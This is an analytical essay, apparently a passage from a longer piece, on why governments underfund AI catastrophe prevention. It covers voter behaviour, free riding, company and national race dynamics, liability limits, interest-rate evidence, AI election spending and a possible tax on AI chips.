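AI safety has few of these advantages. Most voters don't see AI models being tested, and the benefits of testing go to everyone. The worst kind of AI disaster might also come without a smaller one first, and if it killed everyone, there would be no second chance to prepare. Voters in Malawi became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly reading that it had worked, but nobody can show voters repeated cases of humanity avoiding extinction and compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

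Smaller AI accidents might give people some warning, but living through disasters seems to affect support for preparedness less than one would expect. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had experienced natural disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. Respondents were more willing to support it when they learned that it was cheap or effective. If the same is true of AI, evidence that safety research works could increase its funding more than a frightening accident would.

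A disaster can still create a brief opportunity to fund prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for projects elsewhere. Experts were already warning about the state's levees before the hurricane.

Even in New Orleans, interest in flood protection soon faded. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller, but a government that waited two years to ask for money would have found much less enthusiasm.

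In one respect, politicians have a stronger reason to prevent an AI catastrophe than to prevent a flood. A president can neglect levees, survive the flood and win votes by sending relief. If AI killed everyone, the president would die too, and there would be no voters left to compensate. However, this incentive affects only politicians who believe the danger is real and expect it within their lifetimes.

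### What this leaves for future generations to explain

Floods and pandemics show that governments can fail to pay for prevention even when living voters are in danger. Disregard for future generations could explain why a government spends no more than suits people alive today, but not why it spends less.

The United States seems to spend far less than that on preventing both natural disasters and global catastrophes. On Shulman and Thornley's less cautious assumptions, their programme against global catastrophes would return about $16 per dollar to Americans already alive. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for natural disasters is $15. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the first depends on a guess about how far the programme would lower the risk and the second has a wide margin of error. Both are averages, so the return on the last dollar would be lower.

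Still, if the two figures are even roughly right, the US government neglects its living citizens' interest in avoiding a global catastrophe about as badly as their interest in avoiding flood damage. Whatever holds back spending on flood prevention could then also explain most of the underspending on catastrophe prevention. If AI timelines are short, most of the victims would be people alive today, but this evidence suggests that this alone would not be enough to get prevention funded.

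## How costs and benefits are divided among people now alive

If a catastrophe came in ten years, people now alive would bear about three quarters of the harm. A short timeline therefore removes most of the externality between generations. The externality among the living remains, because anyone who pays for protection, or gives up profit for it, shares the benefit with eight billion people. A citizen receives almost none of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and an AI company receives very little, but a large country receives enough to make a good deal of spending worthwhile.

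### A citizen who gives $1,000

Suppose an American gives $1,000 towards preventing global catastrophes, and the money works as well as Shulman and Thornley assume for their $400 billion programme. Her risk of death falls by about 1.4 in a trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the gift is worth about a seven-hundredth of a cent to her and about $4,600 to Americans as a whole. If she considers only her own interests, she should keep the money. Giving would be worthwhile to her only if she valued the lives of some 72 million other people as highly as her own.

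A shorter timeline hardly changes this. If the danger comes in the next decade instead of the next century, her return rises from zero to 1/700 of a cent.

The same woman could sensibly vote for a tax. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their programme would give her safety worth more than her $1,200 share of the cost, because everyone else's money would protect her too. They add that some people will pay for a moral cause only if they know others are paying, so a tax can also suit altruists.

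Donors spend far more than governments on reducing catastrophe risk. If free riding among citizens were the main obstacle, governments should spend far more, because only they can make everybody pay. A billionaire who funds safety research gets the same tiny share of the protection as anyone else, so self-interest cannot explain these gifts. Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care about future generations will also do the campaigning that nobody has a selfish reason to do. Free riding may explain why so few others campaign for a tax, but it does not explain why officials fail to fund a programme that most voters would accept.

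### A company that gains from speed

The staff and owners of an AI company would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, but they are a tiny share of the people at risk and keep much of the profit from moving fast. Suppose an early release raises the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, the added risk is a $10,000 loss to an employee and a $3.3 trillion loss to Americans as a whole. The employee still gains overall if the release raises the value of her shares by more than $10,000.

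Her own risk of dying matters more to her when the danger is large. If the release raised that risk by ten percentage points, she would want at least $1 million in compensation, and probably much more, since few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death at the rate they accept for small risks. Fear for their own lives may therefore stop insiders from taking enormous risks, but not from taking smaller ones that are still far too high for everyone else.

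A company that slows down alone may not even make its own staff safer, because a rival can release a similar system a few months later. Shulman and Thornley warn that competing companies and countries may cut corners, and that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the true risk is 10%, each company is equally likely to estimate it at 5%, 10% or 15%, and a company launches only if its estimate is 5%. A single company has a one-in-three chance of launching. With five companies judging independently, the chance that at least one launches is 87%, even though each company's estimates are honest and correct on average.

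Companies' behavior fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up, which is consistent with accepting a joint slowdown but not a solo one. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would behave the same way.

Speed also has benefits that companies do not capture. If AI brings a cure forward by five years, the developer collects only part of what those years are worth to patients. Jones writes of "huge externalities" from AI labs' actions and thinks the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off. That alone does not show that companies move too fast, since the harms to outsiders are a reason to slow down and the benefits to outsiders are a reason to speed up.

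### A country with 4% of the world's people

About 96% of the people saved by an American safety programme would be foreigners. Yet Shulman and Thornley find that the benefits of their programme to the United States exceed its costs even if only Americans now alive are counted. Free riding between states can explain why the US would spend less than is best for the world, but not why it spends less than is best for its own citizens.

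The US also has little foreign spending to free ride on. The British institute and the EU's testing unit together cost about $100 million a year, a tenth of what the programme would spend on AI. Free riding also predicts that the country with the most people should be the most willing to pay, because it keeps the most benefit, but Britain spends far more on its institute than the US spends on its testing centre. American officials could be relying on private donors instead, but until recently donors also gave very little.

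Free riding matters for more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, Americans would gain only $646 billion, so the US should not pay for it alone. A coalition of about 510 million people who valued their lives as highly as Americans do would break even. Governments also sometimes consider effects on foreigners without a cost-sharing deal, as the Biden administration did when it included harm to other countries in its estimate of the cost of carbon emissions.

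### When the cost is a lost lead

Slowing AI differs from paying for safety research because a country that slows down alone may fall behind a rival. Suppose a slowdown in either the US or China cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1.8 trillion to each country. The country that slows down loses $1 trillion in delayed growth. If it slows down alone, it also loses an advantage worth $1.5 trillion, which its rival gains.

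| | China slows | China does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | +$2.6 trillion | −$0.7 trillion |
| **US does not slow** | +$3.3 trillion | 0 |

*Gain or loss to the United States. The costs are illustrative, and China's position is the mirror image.*

The US does better by not slowing, whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so neither slows, and each forgoes the $2.6 trillion it would gain if both did. If there were no lead to lose, the US would gain $0.8 trillion by slowing alone, even though most of the people it saved would live in other countries. In this example, the deadlock is caused by rivalry rather than by America's small share of the world's population.

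President Trump opposes regulating AI, and China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The table would predict both positions. But Trump has also dismissed warnings of extinction, and a government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to slow down even if its rival does. Doubling the US testing centre's $10 million budget would not make the country lose its lead, so rivalry is a poor explanation for why the budget is so small, even if it explains the reluctance to slow AI.

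The two countries could still agree to slow down together. A short timeline helps because the people who would benefit are alive to bargain, but it leaves them few years to reach an agreement.

### Liability and insurance

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have good reason to be careful, but a court cannot take more than the company owns. With $1 trillion in assets, a company could pay for 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. Any further deaths would cost its owners nothing. A 1% chance of killing every American has an expected cost of $33 trillion, while the owners' expected loss is $10 billion. If everyone died, no court would remain and the owners would have lost their company anyway, so liability would give them no extra reason to prevent extinction.

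Insurance has the same limit, because nobody could make or pay a claim after extinction. A government could require companies to insure against smaller disasters, and insurers would want to inspect the companies they cover. But a policy that covers the first $10 billion of harm gives the insurer a financial stake in only the first 1,000 deaths, at $10 million per death. Such insurance would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent very large ones.

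Share prices do not fill the gap either. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, observe that investors presumably place no value on payouts after human extinction. The price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same date therefore depends only on futures in which somebody survives to spend the money. An investor choosing between an AI company's shares and a government bond can ignore extinction, because it would make both worthless. As a result, the company's share price can reward it for speed without penalising it, relative to the bond, for the chance that it kills everyone.

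### What interest rates can show

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end, but people who expect it might save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this the basis of a test in a 2023 essay. They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

In the formula r = ρ + σg, r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, including their chance of dying. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or become rich, so money becomes scarcer for borrowers and r rises. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

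Some evidence suggests that people plan this way when they expect to die early. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), the academic version of the essay, cites a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education.

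At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. The model in the essay predicted 2.8% if transformative AI would never arrive, and 5.9% under a forecast that gave it a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. A 50% chance of arrival within five years would have added 13 percentage points. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors either expected transformative AI to take much longer or were badly wrong.

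Even if the model is right, interest rates reveal very little about danger. Raising the chance that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because extinction and extreme wealth discourage saving about equally. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 0.1% a year, which would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the rate. That would be hard to detect, because interest rates often move by more for other reasons. Yet a risk of this size was enough to justify substantial spending in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

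Later studies have made the signal harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi examined yields, the returns investors get on bonds, around the time of 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts the opposite, that AI progress should raise yields. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

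In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world of unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. It is hard to believe that investors became that much less afraid of extinction, since a single release would have had to remove nearly all the yearly risk that Ord attributes to AI, and there were 30 releases.

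Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, or it may improve public finances and so make government bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which the gains from AI are unevenly shared. In his model, the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Investors may have feared the open models more or expected them to spread prosperity more widely, but the direction of yields can't show which.

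Long-term rates have risen considerably since 2022, though probably not mainly because of AI. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the nominal ten-year yield reached 5.34% in the autumn, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) found that the sharp fall in technology shares after the November election had almost no effect on long-term yields, and blames deficits for their rise.

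"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the underlying real interest rate, which excludes temporary influences. This rate has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases, so AI news does not seem to explain the rise. Together these studies suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they do not show whether investors expect it to kill them.

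Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet that interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues point out that this bet fails if catastrophe strikes before other investors change their minds. Borrowing avoids that problem, because someone who expects to die before the debt falls due can spend the money now. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to pay for AI safety. A selfish borrower would spend the money on herself, since a gift to safety research would bring her almost no protection. People can therefore gain from foreseeing a catastrophe while having hardly any market incentive to prevent it.

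### Money in elections

Companies that stand to lose billions from a safety law have a much stronger reason to fight it than any one voter has to support it. Suppose a law costs AI companies $5 billion and gives every American safety worth $100. Americans would gain $33 billion in total, but a selfish voter would not spend even $100 on a campaign for the law, because the campaign will probably succeed or fail without her. The companies could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on blocking the law and still save money.

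AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The $79 million is nearly eight times the yearly allocation of the US testing centre. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Stan describes the industry's aims as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

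Public First, a rival network to Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in the New York primary he lost, while Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. A company may have selfish reasons to support regulation if it would accept costly precautions as long as its rivals had to take them too.

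Neither side got much for its money at the polls. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

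The money may still influence politicians who want to avoid being targeted next. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against the co-author of a safety law might decide not to write one, and election results would not show that. Private lobbying is also hard to trace. The Senate's draft AI bill would have overridden state laws, as Leading the Future wants, but that does not prove the provision was included because of the industry's spending.

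Election spending is unlikely to be the main cause of the neglect, because governments had spent very little on AI safety for years before Leading the Future began in August 2025. Companies also have much less reason to oppose a larger budget for safety research than to oppose a law that slows them down.

### A tax on AI chips

Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, and spend the revenue on safety research. He does not propose a rate. Such a tax would prevent companies in the same country from relying on one another to fund the research, because they would all have to pay. Jacobs and Matthews's findings suggest that voters would be more willing to support the tax if the law reserved the money for safety.

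Even a low tax on AI chips would raise a lot compared with present budgets. The big technology companies invested at least $250 billion in AI in 2025. If half of that went on chips, a 1% tax would have raised $1.25 billion, 125 times the US testing centre's allocation. Raising 1% of US GDP would take a tax of about 250% if companies kept buying as many chips as before, but they would buy fewer at that price.

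A government could also use the tax to discourage dangerous development. The right rate would depend on how much the chips add to the risk. If a year's chip purchases, worth $125 billion, raised the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, the harm to Americans would be about $18 billion, which would justify a tax of about 15%. If they raised it by 0.1 percentage points, the tax should be about 1,450%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Any benefits of AI to people other than its makers and customers would justify a lower rate.

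A chip tax would also make safety research more expensive, because companies need chips to test a model as well as to train one. A rebate for safety work would solve that problem, but it would give companies a reason to label ordinary product development as safety work.

The objection that the tax would let China take the lead is weak if the rate is 1%. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 1% cut in its compute would set it back by less than three days. At 250%, the US could lose its lead, and it would probably need China to agree to a similar tax.
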